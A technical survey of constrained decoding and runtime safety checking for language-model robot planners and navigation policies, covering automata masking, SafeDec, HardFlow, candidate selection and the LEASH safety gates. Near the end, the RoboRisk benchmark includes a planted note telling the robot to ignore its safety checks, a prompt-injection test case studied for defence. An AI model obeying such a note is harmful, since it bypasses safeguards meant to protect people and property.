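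With a limit of six tokens, the decoder would also have to forbid " wash" on the second move, because spelling the room's name in two tokens leaves too few for the lab. With a limit of three, no plan fits, and the program can report this before the model generates anything.

Asadulaev proves that this is the least restrictive rule that works. If a mask allows even one token that the rule forbids, some model will generate it and run out of space. The rule also has no effect on most of the text. On the JSON formats tested, it could forbid a token only within the last 17 to 38 tokens.

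It guarantees a valid ending, but the ending may be poor. As the limit shrank, a description of an event first left out most of the attendees, then gave empty strings for the venue and city. A robot plan under a tight limit would likewise leave out whatever the formula doesn't require.

### Keeping a finished plan in reserve

Some automata have too many states for a program to compute every distance in advance. Zhang (2026) worked with one in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, where the task was to turn an English sentence into a graph of its meaning, written as text. The text can refer to a concept that the model hasn't written yet, and the model must then write it later, much as a robot that opens a fridge must later close it. The number of tokens needed to finish depends on all such open obligations.

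Zhang compared several decoders under a fixed limit:

- The local mask forbids only tokens that the automaton rejects immediately, and takes no account of the limit.
- The fixed reserve stops the local mask a set number of tokens early and adds an ending built by a simple program.
- Accepting-path decoding keeps a complete, checked ending in memory at all times.

For the washing robot, accepting-path decoding would start with "Goto washroom, Goto lab" in memory. If the model prefers to go to the office first, a program tries to build an ending from there and runs it through the automaton. If the ending is valid and fits within the limit, the decoder writes the model's token and stores the new ending. If not, it tries the model's next choices in order. If it reaches the next token of the stored ending, it writes that token. Each step either stores a new valid ending or moves one token along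 the old one, so the output always finishes within the limit, even if the program often fails to build an ending.

The tests used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, on 1,132 sentences. Each cell gives a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to the correct graph, then the percentage of valid outputs. Invalid outputs score zero.

| Decoder | 58 tokens | 68 tokens | 78 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
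| Local mask | 80.4 / 86.9 | 86.4 / 93.6 | 89.5 / 97.0 | 91.4 / 99.1 |
| Reserve of 16 tokens | 86.6 / 98.9 | 89.9 / 99.7 | 91.1 / 99.7 | 91.8 / 99.8 |
| Accepting-path decoding | 90.3 / 100 | 91.4 / 100 | 91.8 / 100 | 92.0 / 100 |

Accepting-path decoding's whole gain over the local mask comes from outputs that the mask had cut off. The fixed reserve completes most of those too, but it stops the model 16 tokens early even when the plan could finish in two. At the 68-token limit, the reserve put invented placeholders into 162 graphs, compared with two for accepting-path decoding. In a second graph format, where finishing mostly means closing brackets, a reserve of eight tokens did practically as well as accepting-path decoding. A fixed reserve is therefore enough if every plan can end in about the same number of steps, as in the washing task but not in a tour of seven rooms.

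Zhang also tried decoding with the local mask past the limit, then going back to the latest point from which a valid ending fit. This matched accepting-path decoding to within 0.1 points, although it deleted up to 27 tokens from an output. The deletions do no harm if the robot waits for the finished plan, but a robot that starts moving while the model is still writing can't take back an action, so it would need the stored ending.

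The quality of the stored ending depends on the program that builds it. When Zhang made that program fail on a quarter of its attempts, accepting-path decoding still finished every graph within 68 tokens, but the score fell to 56.4. A decoder without a stored ending got stuck on 333 of the 1,132 sentences and scored 34.6. For robots, a classical planner could supply endings that would at least reach the goal.

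### Waiting for the first rejected token

The local mask and accepting-path decoding both took 30 to 40 percent longer per graph than free decoding, compared with 6 percent for XGrammar-2. Much of this work is unnecessary if the decoder is greedy, always taking the most probable token. Greedy decoding gives the same text with or without a mask up to the first token that the mask would reject (Zhang's lazy-masking proposition).

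The proof is short. Let v* be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and A the set of allowed tokens. If v* is in A, then

$$\arg\max_{v \in A} p(v) = \arg\max_{v} p(v) = v^*,$$

so both decoders write v*. They then have the same text and the same probabilities for the next step, and the argument repeats until v* falls outside A.

A program can let the model write freely and check the text against the automaton afterwards. If the plan is "Goto office, Goto lab, Goto washroom", the first token the automaton rejects is " lab". The program keeps "Goto office, Goto", turns on the mask and continues from there. The result is the same plan that masking from the start would have produced, including any distortion that masking causes.

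In practice, tiny numerical differences between runs can break ties differently. On the development data, Zhang found 436 free outputs with a rejected token. The two decoders agreed up to that token in 429 of them and diverged one token earlier in the other seven. All 2,960 outputs without a rejected token were identical under both decoders.

Lazy masking should be cheap, because errors tend to come late. The parser trained on the least data failed on 23.9 percent of test sentences, and the median first error came 71 percent of the way through the text. Rewriting the remainder would add roughly 7 percent to the number of tokens. For the best parser, which failed on 4.4 percent, it would add about half a percent. (These are estimates from the error rates, not measured times.)

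The program could also test each token as soon as the model chooses it, as Mündler and colleagues do for program code. This wastes no tokens, but the model may have to wait for the test. Neither version works unmodified with Meta-Ctrl's lookahead, which changes the ranking of allowed tokens and so can alter the plan before any rejection. With random sampling, the proposition holds only if both decoders use the same random numbers.

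### When masking is faster than rejection

Suppose a plan has n tokens, one model run takes time c, the mask adds m per token, and preparing the token index takes K. A free draft passes the check with probability p, and drafts are independent, so whole-plan rejection writes 1/p drafts on average. Checking a finished draft takes almost no time. Then

$$T_{mask} = K + n(c+m), \qquad T_{rej} = \frac{nc}{p},$$

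and masking is faster when

$$p < \frac{1}{1 + m/c + K/(nc)}.$$

Both methods need the automaton for the rules, so its cost cancels out.

With times like XGrammar-2's (c = 10 milliseconds, m = 0.1 and K = 10) and a plan of 43 tokens, masking is faster unless more than 97 percent of drafts pass. With Meta-Ctrl's times, that threshold falls to 28 percent, because the format automaton takes 2.3 seconds to build and the plan takes only 0.9 seconds to write. Llama 3 8B succeeded on 21.3 percent of household tasks without a constraint. If that were its chance of passing on every task, masking would take 3.2 seconds and rejection 4.2. For an equally fast model that passed 75 percent of the time, rejection would take only 1.2 seconds. Reusing the format automaton for several tasks in the same room would raise the threshold again.

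Masking is more useful for longer plans, because each additional action is another chance to fail. Suppose each action the model proposes has a 95 percent chance of being permitted, regardless of the actions before it. The table gives the average number of actions the model has to write to produce one accepted plan.

| Method | Plan of 10 actions | Plan of 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 10 | 50 |
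| Action-by-action rejection | 10.5 | 52.6 |
| Whole-plan rejection, stopping at the first violation | 13.4 | 240 |
| Whole-plan rejection, finishing every draft | 16.7 | 650 |

Real failures cluster on hard tasks, so rejection works less well on those tasks than an average suggests. With the least training data, 55 percent of Zhang's random samples were invalid. If failures were independent, eight samples would all fail for fewer than 1 percent of sentences, but they all failed for 10.2 percent, mostly long ones. A planner that relies on rejection would be fast on most commands but could keep sampling almost indefinitely on a few.

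Whole-plan rejection can become faster than action-by-action rejection when the model is remote, because each call adds a fixed delay for the network and for reading the prompt, on top of the time to write the text. Suppose the delay is 1 second and each action takes 0.1 seconds to write. For the ten-action plan, whole-plan rejection takes about 3.3 seconds, while action-by-action rejection takes 11.6 because it needs a separate call for every action. For the fifty-action plan, the times are 78 and 58 seconds. Masking would produce the fifty-action plan in a single call of about 6 seconds, but only if the company that runs the model lets users run their own automaton inside its decoder.

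## SafeDec: constraining the movement commands of a navigation policy

The planners described so far write steps such as "Goto lab" and leave the movement to the robot's controllers. A navigation policy chooses each small movement itself, based on camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug". After the robot moves, the camera takes a new image and the policy chooses again. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies masking to such policies.

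SafeDec was tested on SPOC, PoliFormer and Flare, three policies built on the same type of neural network as language models. At each step, the policy gives a probability to every action in a short fixed list. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026), which uses the same three policies, lists their shared movements: 0.2 metres forwards or backwards, and turns of 30 or 6 degrees in either direction. Each movement is a single token, so a mask can't force the robot into the wrong action halfway through a name, as it did in the red box example.

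A program can read the next label from "goto lab" because the command names its destination, but "forward" may be harmless or forbidden depending on where the robot is. According to *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, a blog post about SafeDec, the main difference from language models is that the constraint concerns the robot's state, while the policy outputs only actions. A decoder therefore needs a model of how the robot moves.

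### Rules about measured quantities

LTL formulas are built from statements that are true or false, while signal temporal logic (STL) formulas are built from comparisons between a measured quantity and a threshold, such as "the robot is more than 0.5 metres from the stairs". STL's temporal operators can also have time limits. For example, F with the interval [0, 60] means "at some point within the next 60 steps".

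Because the basic statements are numerical, STL can also measure how well a path obeys a rule. This measure is the robustness score, ρ. It is positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- For "d is greater than c", ρ is d − c.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
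- "Always" takes the smallest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from the stairs, and its distances at four time steps are 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 metres. The margins are 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 metres, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.1.

Kapoor and colleagues use four kinds of rule about regions of the floor, written R₀, R₁ and so on.

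| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | G(not R₁ and not R₂ and …) | stay out of all the forbidden regions |
| Geofence | G(R₁ or R₂ or …) | stay inside the allowed regions |
| Ordering | G(not R₂) or ((not R₂) U R₁) | don't enter R₂ before R₁ |
| No return | G(R₀ → G(not R₀ → G not R₀)) | after leaving R₀, never go back in |

If R₁ is the washroom and R₂ is the lab, the ordering rule is the pure prohibition from the washing task. None of the four rules requires the robot to go anywhere, because Kapoor and colleagues consider only safety formulas.

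### From a prediction to a movement

At each step, SafeDec does the following:

1. The policy computes a logit for every action, a raw score that a standard function (softmax) turns into a probability.
2. A motion model predicts where each action would take the robot.
3. The program adds the predicted position to the path so far and evaluates the formula.
4. It changes the logits according to the result.
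5. It converts the new logits into probabilities and draws an action, and the robot moves.

The motion model treats the robot as a unicycle, a point with a position (x, z) on the floor and a heading θ. If an action moves it by a distance d or turns it by an angle ω, then

$$x' = x + d\cos\theta, \qquad z' = z + d\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \omega .$$

Step 4 has two versions. Hard constrained decoding masks every violating action, as SELP does with place names, by setting its logit to minus infinity. Robust constrained decoding keeps every action possible but raises the logits of safer ones:

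$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha r_i},$$

where z_i is the original logit of action i, r_i is the robustness of the path that ends with it, and α and β set the strength of the push.

For example, suppose the robot is facing a forbidden square 0.15 metres away and has never been closer to it. The policy wants to drive on. (The probabilities in the table are invented, and α is 1 and β is 10.)

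| Action | Predicted position | Policy alone | Hard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.05 m inside | 85% | 0% | 41% |
| Turn left | 0.15 m outside | 6% | 40% | 24% |
| Turn right | 0.15 m outside | 5% | 33% | 20% |
| Back | 0.35 m outside | 4% | 27% | 16% |

Robust decoding halves the chance of a violation here but leaves it high. A larger β would lower it further. Robust decoding also scores "Back" no higher than a turn, although "Back" takes the robot further from the square. This is because the robustness of "always" is the smallest margin on the whole path, and that margin is already 0.15 metres.

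The same property causes trouble after a violation. Once the robot is 0.05 metres inside the square, no later movement can bring the score of the whole path above −0.05. Driving out and turning on the spot then score the same, so the formula doesn't help the robot leave. An earlier version of *SafeDec* scored only the predicted position. That would reward driving out, but it can't enforce the ordering or no-return rules, which depend on where the robot has been.

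### How this differs from an automaton

If each region is an atomic proposition, all four rules have small automata. Avoidance and geofencing need two states (fine and failed), ordering needs three, and no return needs four. A program could track the automaton's state and forbid any action whose predicted position leads to *failed*. It would forbid exactly the same actions as hard constrained decoding, without keeping the path in memory.

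Evaluating the formula directly handles time limits without extra states, whereas an automaton for "within 60 steps" has to count the steps. It also gives the margin that robust decoding needs. Kapoor and colleagues add that SELP's logic can't express a bound such as "within 0.1 metres of the goal". This is only partly right. An LTL proposition can stand for any region, including a circle of that size, but it wouldn't give a margin.

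The important difference is that SELP and Safety Chip look for a path from the current automaton state to an accepting one, while SafeDec checks only that no rule has been broken up to the next predicted position. For these four rules the two tests agree, because every automaton state except *failed* still has a path to acceptance. Neither test checks whether the robot can physically follow that path.

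### Results in simulated houses

Kapoor and colleagues ran the policies in 200 program-generated houses in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. For the avoidance rule, they placed forbidden one-metre squares at random. For the geofence, they chose a random subset of rooms in each house. They compared both versions of SafeDec with the policy alone and with filtering. In filtering, the policy draws an action as usual, but if that action would break the rule, the robot turns on the spot instead.

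In the table, each cell gives the percentage of runs that obeyed the rule, then the percentage that completed the task.

| Rule and policy | Policy alone | Filtering | Hard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Avoidance, Flare | 75.5 / 82.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
| Avoidance, PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
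| Geofence, SPOC | 78.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 76.5 | 95.5 / 80.0 |
| Geofence, Flare | 68.0 / 81.0 | 100 / 66.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 80.0 / 71.5 |
| Geofence, PoliFormer | 73.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

The 100 percent figures follow from the design, as they did for Safety Chip, because the decoder and the scoring use the same formula. Task success is more informative, and hard decoding beats filtering on it by 0.5 to 5 points. With 200 runs, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all six favor hard decoding, so masking probably has a small advantage over a fixed evasive turn.

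A user wants a run that does the task and obeys the rule, and hard decoding most likely produces such runs more often than the policy alone in all six rows. Its task success is between 1 and 13.5 points lower, but the policy alone's successes include runs in which it drove through a forbidden square to reach the mug. SPOC alone obeyed the avoidance rule in 72.0 percent of runs, so it can't have both obeyed and succeeded more often than that, while hard decoding did both in 72.5 percent. Hard decoding also exceeds this upper bound for the other two policies under the avoidance rule. Under the geofence, it comes within 1.5 points of the bound, which the policy alone would reach only if every run that obeyed the rule also succeeded. If obedience and success were unrelated, the policy alone would do both in only 55 to 64 percent of runs.

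The totals don't show whether robust decoding is even better. For SPOC under the avoidance rule, the share of runs that both obeyed and succeeded could be from 69 to 76 percent. Kapoor and colleagues consider robust decoding the better trade-off where an occasional violation is acceptable. It can't replace the hard version for a rule that must always hold, because it broke the rules in 4.5 to 20 percent of runs.

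The best value of β also depends on the policy. For PoliFormer, raising β to 10 improved both obedience and task success, while raising it further improved obedience but reduced task success. For Flare, any increase reduced task success.

Some of the lost success is unavoidable, because a robot that follows the rule can't reach the mug if it is outside the allowed rooms. But the policy also gets no information about the rule. The forbidden squares are defined only in the formula and look like open floor to the camera, so the policy keeps trying to drive into them. Each time, the mask makes the robot turn, but the next image still shows a clear way ahead, and the robot may waste many steps at the edge of the square. Safety Chip would have given the planner an explanation of the obstacle.

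Kapoor and colleagues argue that hard decoding stays closer than filtering to the policy's learnt behaviour. Their stated ideal is the policy's own distribution over whole paths, restricted to the paths that obey the rule. Sampling whole plans and rejecting those that break the rule would give this distribution. To support their argument, they cite Park and colleagues on how enforcing constraints distorts a language model's output. But their criticism was of masking, and hard decoding has the same distortion because it is a form of masking.

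Evaluating the formula takes about 10 microseconds per step, which is negligible compared with the time needed to run a large neural network on a camera image. SafeDec can accept a new rule immediately, whereas SafeVLA, which trains the policy itself to avoid unsafe behaviour, would need new training for each rule. Kapoor and colleagues report that SafeDec also substantially reduced the remaining safety violations of two policies already trained to avoid unsafe behaviour.

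### When the prediction is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the robot moves as the model predicts. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues added random errors to each movement, typically 1 centimetre in position (5 percent of a forward step) and 1 degree in heading (about 3 percent of a large turn).

With these errors, obedience to the avoidance rule under hard decoding fell from 100 percent to 96.0 for SPOC, 95.5 for Flare and 97.0 for PoliFormer. Under robust decoding, it fell from 93.0 to 88.0, from 83.0 to 81.0 and from 87.5 to 84.0, respectively. Kapoor and colleagues call this graceful degradation, and the drops are small, but going from no violations to about one run in 25 is a large change for a rule that must never be broken. The errors were also modest, and a wheel slipping on a rug could easily cause larger ones.

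They had expected robust decoding to cope better with a wrong model, because it never rules out an action completely and so leaves the robot a way to recover. The test gives little support for this, since both versions lost similar amounts and hard decoding remained well ahead for every policy.

A simple improvement to the published version of hard decoding would be to use the robustness score to forbid any action with a predicted margin below 5 centimetres, instead of below zero. A typical error of 1 centimetre would then almost never take the robot across the line. But the decoder would also need a rule for choosing actions once the robot drifts into that margin, where even standing still counts as a violation. The published rule has a similar gap after a real violation, because every continuation of the path then breaks an "always" rule and the formula, taken literally, forbids every action.

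### When one step ahead is not enough

Even with a perfect motion model, a decoder that looks only one step ahead can let the robot reach a position from which every next action breaks the rule. This couldn't happen in the experiments, because the robot could always turn on the spot without changing its position, and a robot that has obeyed any of the four rules so far can keep obeying it by staying where it is. The perfect scores therefore depend on the robot's ability to stop instantly as well as on the decoder.

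A heavier robot can't do that. Suppose it travels at 1 metre per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. It needs 0.5 metres to stop. At 0.6 metres from a forbidden region it could still brake in time, but SafeDec also permits it to drive on, because the next position, 0.4 metres away, is outside the region. Even if the robot then brakes at every step, it crosses the line on the third braking step, when the decoder has no permitted action left.

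Time limits cause the same problem for a robot that can stop. For example, "stay out of the corridor from step 10 to step 20" is a safety rule, and being in the corridor at step 9 doesn't break it. But a robot that is 1 metre from the exit at step 9 needs five forward movements to get out and has time for only one. The decoder should have started moving it towards the exit at step 5.

Yüksel and Aksaray deal with this by looking ahead to the end of the rule's time limit. They add a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the formula. For each candidate action, the program simulates taking that action and then following the second policy for the remaining time. It masks the action unless the resulting path satisfies the formula. Every permitted action therefore comes with a known way to finish, much like the stored ending in Zhang's accepting-path decoding. If the second policy can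 satisfy the formula from the start and the motion model is exact, the robot always has a permitted action and eventually satisfies the formula. If an error leaves the robot with no permitted action, the second policy takes over.

The method can also enforce rules about what a robot must do, which SafeDec leaves out. In one demonstration, Flare had to find an alarm clock while a rule required the robot to reach its charger within 150 steps, stay there for 10 steps, and never enter the bedroom. Flare alone drove straight to the clock in the bedroom, but with the rule enforced, the robot charged first and then found another clock in the bathroom.

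In a larger test in a single house, the robot had to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others while looking for a laptop. All three policies broke this rule in every run on their own and satisfied it in all 200 runs with the method. The effect on success at finding the laptop depended on the second policy, which Yüksel and Aksaray trained in two ways. SPOC's success rate fell from 81.5 percent to 71.5 with one version and 59.0 with the other, while Flare's fell from 100 to 99.0 and 95.5. These drops probably occurred because the program rejects an action whenever the second policy can't satisfy the rule afterward, even if another policy could. A weak second policy therefore makes the mask too strict, much as an incomplete type checker does for program code. The second policy also has to suit the formula, and with the training methods used here, a new rule can require training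 before the robot starts, which SafeDec avoids.

### Models without action tokens

Some robot policies don't choose from a list of actions at all, so there is nothing to mask. A flow-matching model starts with random numbers and changes them together, over many small steps, into a complete trajectory. Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, constrain only the final result, because the intermediate versions are partly noise and the robot never follows them. At each step, the program estimates the trajectory x̄ that the model is heading for and solves

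$$\min_{\hat x}\; C(\hat x) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat x - \bar x \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\hat x) \le 0 .$$

Here C is a cost such as the distance left to the target, h(x̂) ≤ 0 expresses the constraints, and λ, which changes from step to step, keeps the solution close to the model's own. The program then steers the unfinished trajectory towards this solution. At the last step it outputs the solution, which satisfies the constraints if such a trajectory exists and the solver finds it. In 50 trials with a simulated robot arm, HardFlow avoided all obstacles in 100 percent of trials, the model alone in 6 percent, and methods that push intermediate versions into the permitted set in at most 76 percent. HardFlow took 0.19 seconds per trajectory, three times as long as the model alone. Since it constrains all the movements in a trajectory together, it can't steer the arm into a dead end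 within that trajectory, as a one-step mask can. However, the arm carries out only the first few movements before it plans again, so a dead end beyond the end of the trajectory remains possible. The constraints also rely on a motion model fitted to data.

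## Sampling candidates and checking them afterwards

Unlike HardFlow, many systems from 2026 only check or compare a model's finished outputs. They do this partly because companies restrict access to their models and partly because some robot policies don't generate tokens.

### What the model interfaces allow

Lookahead needs the model's probabilities, but OpenAI's API does not return them for at least some of its models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," which GPT-5-series models return.

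Masking is easier to offer because the company can apply it on its own computers without revealing any probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, Claude samples only tokens that fit a JSON Schema, a developer's description of the permitted fields and values. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same guarantee for Claude's replies.

A schema mainly controls format, but OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes a setting that can enforce rules about order. The developer lists the functions the model may call and can restrict the model to some of them for each request. For the washing task, "Goto office", "Goto washroom" and "Goto lab" could each be a function. A program outside the model would track the automaton's state and exclude "Goto lab" from the allowed functions until the robot has washed. This masks whole actions without access to any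 probabilities, but it needs a separate request for every action. The program must also turn off parallel calls, or the model could choose two actions before the program updates the automaton's state.

OpenAI's interface can cover a whole plan in one request as well. OpenAI's *Class CustomToolInputFormat.Grammar* lets a developer attach a grammar to a tool's input, written either as a regular expression or in a notation called Lark. LangChain's *custom tool* has an example that accepts only sums and products of whole numbers. Every finite automaton has an equivalent regular expression. With O, W and L for going to the office, washroom and lab, the one for the washing task is

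$$O^*\, W\, (O \mid W)^*\, L\, (O \mid W \mid L)^* ,$$

where the star means "any number of times". For large automata the expression can become enormous, but a Lark grammar needs only about one rule per state. SELP's average drone automaton would take about 354 rules, which a company's engine may or may not accept.

A robot's owner can get masking from a hosted model, at least for small automata, but not lookahead. Open models allow both. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage*, for example, describes formats that restrict single tokens as well as strings.

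None of this helps with a service that returns only movements. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two such services, the Dream API and PokeBot's RoboAPI, and could not add their own checks to either.

### Choosing the candidate that advances the automaton

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) uses an automaton with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. Running the policy several times from the same camera image gives different sequences, so one may lead towards a drawer and another towards a light switch.

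The automaton can't take movements as input, so a second model predicts their outcome. Zoellner and colleagues train it on the same demonstrations as the policy, and use no formulas in training either model. For each short sequence in a demonstration, the second model learns to predict the next label that differs from the current one, even if the change comes long after the sequence ends. It therefore predicts from a movement towards the switch that the light will soon be on.

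When the user supplies a formula, a program translates it into an automaton and gives each state q a value

$$v(q) = \gamma^{d(q)},$$

where d(q) is the smallest number of transitions from q to an accepting state and γ is between 0 and 1. Accepting states have value 1, and states that can't reach one have value 0. Each candidate A then gets the score

$$U(A) = \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q, A)\, v(q'),$$

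the average value of the automaton's next state according to the prediction. The robot carries out the candidate with the highest score, observes the new label, updates the automaton and asks the policy for new candidates.

For the washing robot, with γ = 0.9 and invented predictions, the scores from *unwashed* would be:

| Candidate | Predicted chance of *wash* | Predicted chance of *lab* | Score |
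|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the washroom | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Between the two doors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Towards the lab | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The middle score is too high because the model predicts each proposition separately and the program multiplies the results as if they were independent. This gives a 25 percent chance to {wash, lab}, the label that no robot can produce, which leads straight to *done*. If the robot were equally likely to enter either room, the correct score would be 0.45. Zoellner and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such correlations.

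The distances in the table also depend on removing the impossible label before computing them. Otherwise *unwashed* and *washed* are both one transition from acceptance, and washing doesn't bring the robot any closer to it.

### Results for navigation, manipulation and a real arm

The first test used a simulated point that moves among four coloured regions. The 10,000 demonstrations each showed a trip to a single region. Four regions allow 1,024 different sequences of five visits, so a method that must see each instruction in training would need a great deal more data. Zoellner and colleagues drew 32 candidates of eight movements each and ran every instruction 50 times. Their controller completed every run for sequences of one to five regions, and also for three more complicated instructions:

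| Instruction | LTLDoG | STL-GPC | DOPPLER | Automaton progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue before green, then five more stops | 0% | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Either of two tours with eight stops | 0% | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| Keep returning to all four regions | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

LTLDoG steers a generated trajectory using a numerical score for satisfying the formula, and DOPPLER joins short segments using a learned estimate of their value for the formula. STL-GPC is the closest comparison because it ranks candidates from the same policy by robustness. Robustness gives useful distances in this environment, so STL-GPC probably fails on long instructions more because it lacks the automaton's record of progress than because it lacks learned predictions.

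The learned predictions matter more in CALVIN, a simulator in which an arm operates a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. If a proposition depends only on whether the light is on, its robustness is the same whether the arm narrowly misses the switch or moves away from it. LTLDoG and another baseline, TeLoGraF, generated trajectories in which the light always changed as requested, but the arm movements in them often failed to produce the change. After its policy trained on six hours of human play, the new controller satisfied six composite instructions in 94.3 percent of runs on average.

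For a test on a real arm, Zoellner and colleagues trained with 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers and pouring into one or both of two bowls. The arm then alternated between the bowls for three full cycles in all five attempts. They don't report decision times, but drawing 32 candidates must take more computation than drawing one.

### When every candidate is bad

The controller always carries out the best candidate, however low its score. If all 32 sequences lead towards the lab, the unwashed robot follows the one with the highest score, perhaps 0.13. It may still turn back, since it chooses again after eight movements. Once it enters the lab, every candidate scores zero, so the automaton can no longer guide the choice. Zoellner and colleagues say that they don't guarantee satisfaction. Stopping the robot when the best score falls below a set minimum would be a simple addition.

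Drawing more candidates helps only if the policy sometimes produces a good one. If 5 percent of its sequences lead to the washroom, there is a 19 percent chance that none of 32 independently drawn candidates will.

For rules about distances and angles, the controller can also repair the chosen sequence. It predicts the robot's path and adjusts the movements to increase the rule's robustness. In three CALVIN tasks, such as turning off a light while avoiding a region, this raised the share of runs that completed the task and satisfied the rule from 14 to 92.7 percent. Repair doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow the rule, because the prediction can be wrong or the adjustment can fail.

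*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) describes a system that removes every candidate that fails a hard check and ranks the rest by a weighted score. If no candidate passes, the system abstains. For robot plans, the hard checks are whether the plan parses, whether its objects exist and whether the arm can reach them.

The robot test shows how much the choice of hard checks matters. Distance from fragile objects affected only the weighted score. In two of the 15 scenes, none of the main model's 12 plans kept a safe distance from these objects, so every selection method chose an unsafe plan. A hard check on distance would have left the robot without a plan in those scenes, which most owners would prefer.

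### Why the gains shrink

Selection can't improve success by more than the first sample's failure rate. If the first sample is right 95 percent of the time, selection can add at most five points. Ramesh and Huang found that selection helped less when the first sample was more accurate, across 14 combinations of model and task that also covered program code and answering questions from documents. Selection added 9 to 21 points where the first sample scored below about 67 percent. The gain faded as the first sample's score approached 80 percent, and in two combinations selection made the result worse.

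The robot plans were near the top of that range. The number of scenes with a successful and safe plan rose from 12 to 13 for one model, stayed at 13 for two, and fell from 12 to 11 for the fourth. A change of one scene could easily be due to chance. Candidates can also be too similar to offer a choice, and one model wrote identical plans in 13 of the 15 scenes.

Most of the benefit came from hard checks and from having several candidates to compare. Weights set by a language model for each task did no better than equal weights. For all four models, ranking robot plans only by whether each action's preconditions held did at least as well as ranking them by the full score. Meta-Ctrl's action automaton enforces the same kind of condition while the model generates its output.

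### Changing an agent's rules

*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* tests how different LTL rules affect Autogrammar, an agent that learns the grammar of a query language from logs of valid and invalid queries. At each step, a language model chooses an action, such as proposing a grammar, testing it or returning the final one. If the action would break a rule, the program rejects it and prompts the model again.

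To keep the agent from wasting time, one rule forbids testing the same grammar twice unless the examples have changed, and another requires the agent to return a grammar once its time is up. The researchers, from Amazon Web Services and Purdue University, compared four rule sets on three query languages. Each table cell gives precision and then recall, in percent. Precision appears to be the share of rejected queries that were invalid, and recall the share of invalid queries that the grammar rejected.

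| Rule set | CloudWatch | Dynatrace | Datadog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rules, no time limit | 99.9 / 55.5 | 100 / 51.4 | 91.0 / 95.0 |
| Efficiency rules, two-hour limit | 98.9 / 17.6 | 100 / 54.5 | 88.3 / 100 |
| The same, no documentation | 98.8 / 58.4 | 97.5 / 64.4 | 76.8 / 100 |
| The same, no query logs | 11.3 / 30.6 | 89.2 / 47.7 | 77.0 / 95.0 |

The efficiency rules made the agent 3.8 times as fast without a significant loss of precision. But the agent with few rules took 461 minutes on average for CloudWatch, which is 3.8 times the two-hour limit, so the deadline alone could explain the entire speedup. The efficiency rules also led to a CloudWatch grammar that caught far fewer invalid queries. Forbidding the agent to read documentation brought recall back to its earlier level, perhaps because the agent then had more of the two hours for the logs.

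When time runs out, the deadline rule permits only "return", so the program has to keep sampling until the model outputs it. A mask would avoid this repeated sampling.

### LEASH: a model as the checker

Zhu and colleagues wanted to prevent harm that is obvious to people but seldom appears in a list of rules, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. Their system, LEASH, uses a separate model to judge each step from the camera images and 13 safety rules in English. It adds three gates to a robot whose planner is a general-purpose model:

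- The task gate checks the user's request before planning starts.
- The action gate checks each action before the robot carries it out.
- The commit gate pauses a long action just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

Each gate uses a fast model called Jev to produce a safety score from 0 to 1, then compares the score with a threshold. Only the task gate can end the task. The other two block the step and return control to the planner. Unlike Safety Chip's reprompting, the gates give no reason for a rejection.

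At the end of October 2026, OpenAI added a similar review to its agent interface, with a model approving or denying requests to use tools.

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on RoboRisk, their own benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real robot arm. Some requests are harmful in themselves. Others become dangerous because of how the robot plans to carry them out, such as moving a cup of water over a laptop because that is the direct path. Danger can also appear partway through a task, such as when a cat jumps into the basket the robot is about to fill. The robot may also find a note telling it to ignore its safety checks, or have to remember that a pan was on the heat. People judged every run. Near misses, such as carrying a knife over a hand, counted as harm. A run counted as a safe success if the robot finished the task safely, or stopped when that was the right response.

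| Planner | Simulation: harm | Simulation: safe success | Real arm: harmful runs of 13 | Real arm: safe successes of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
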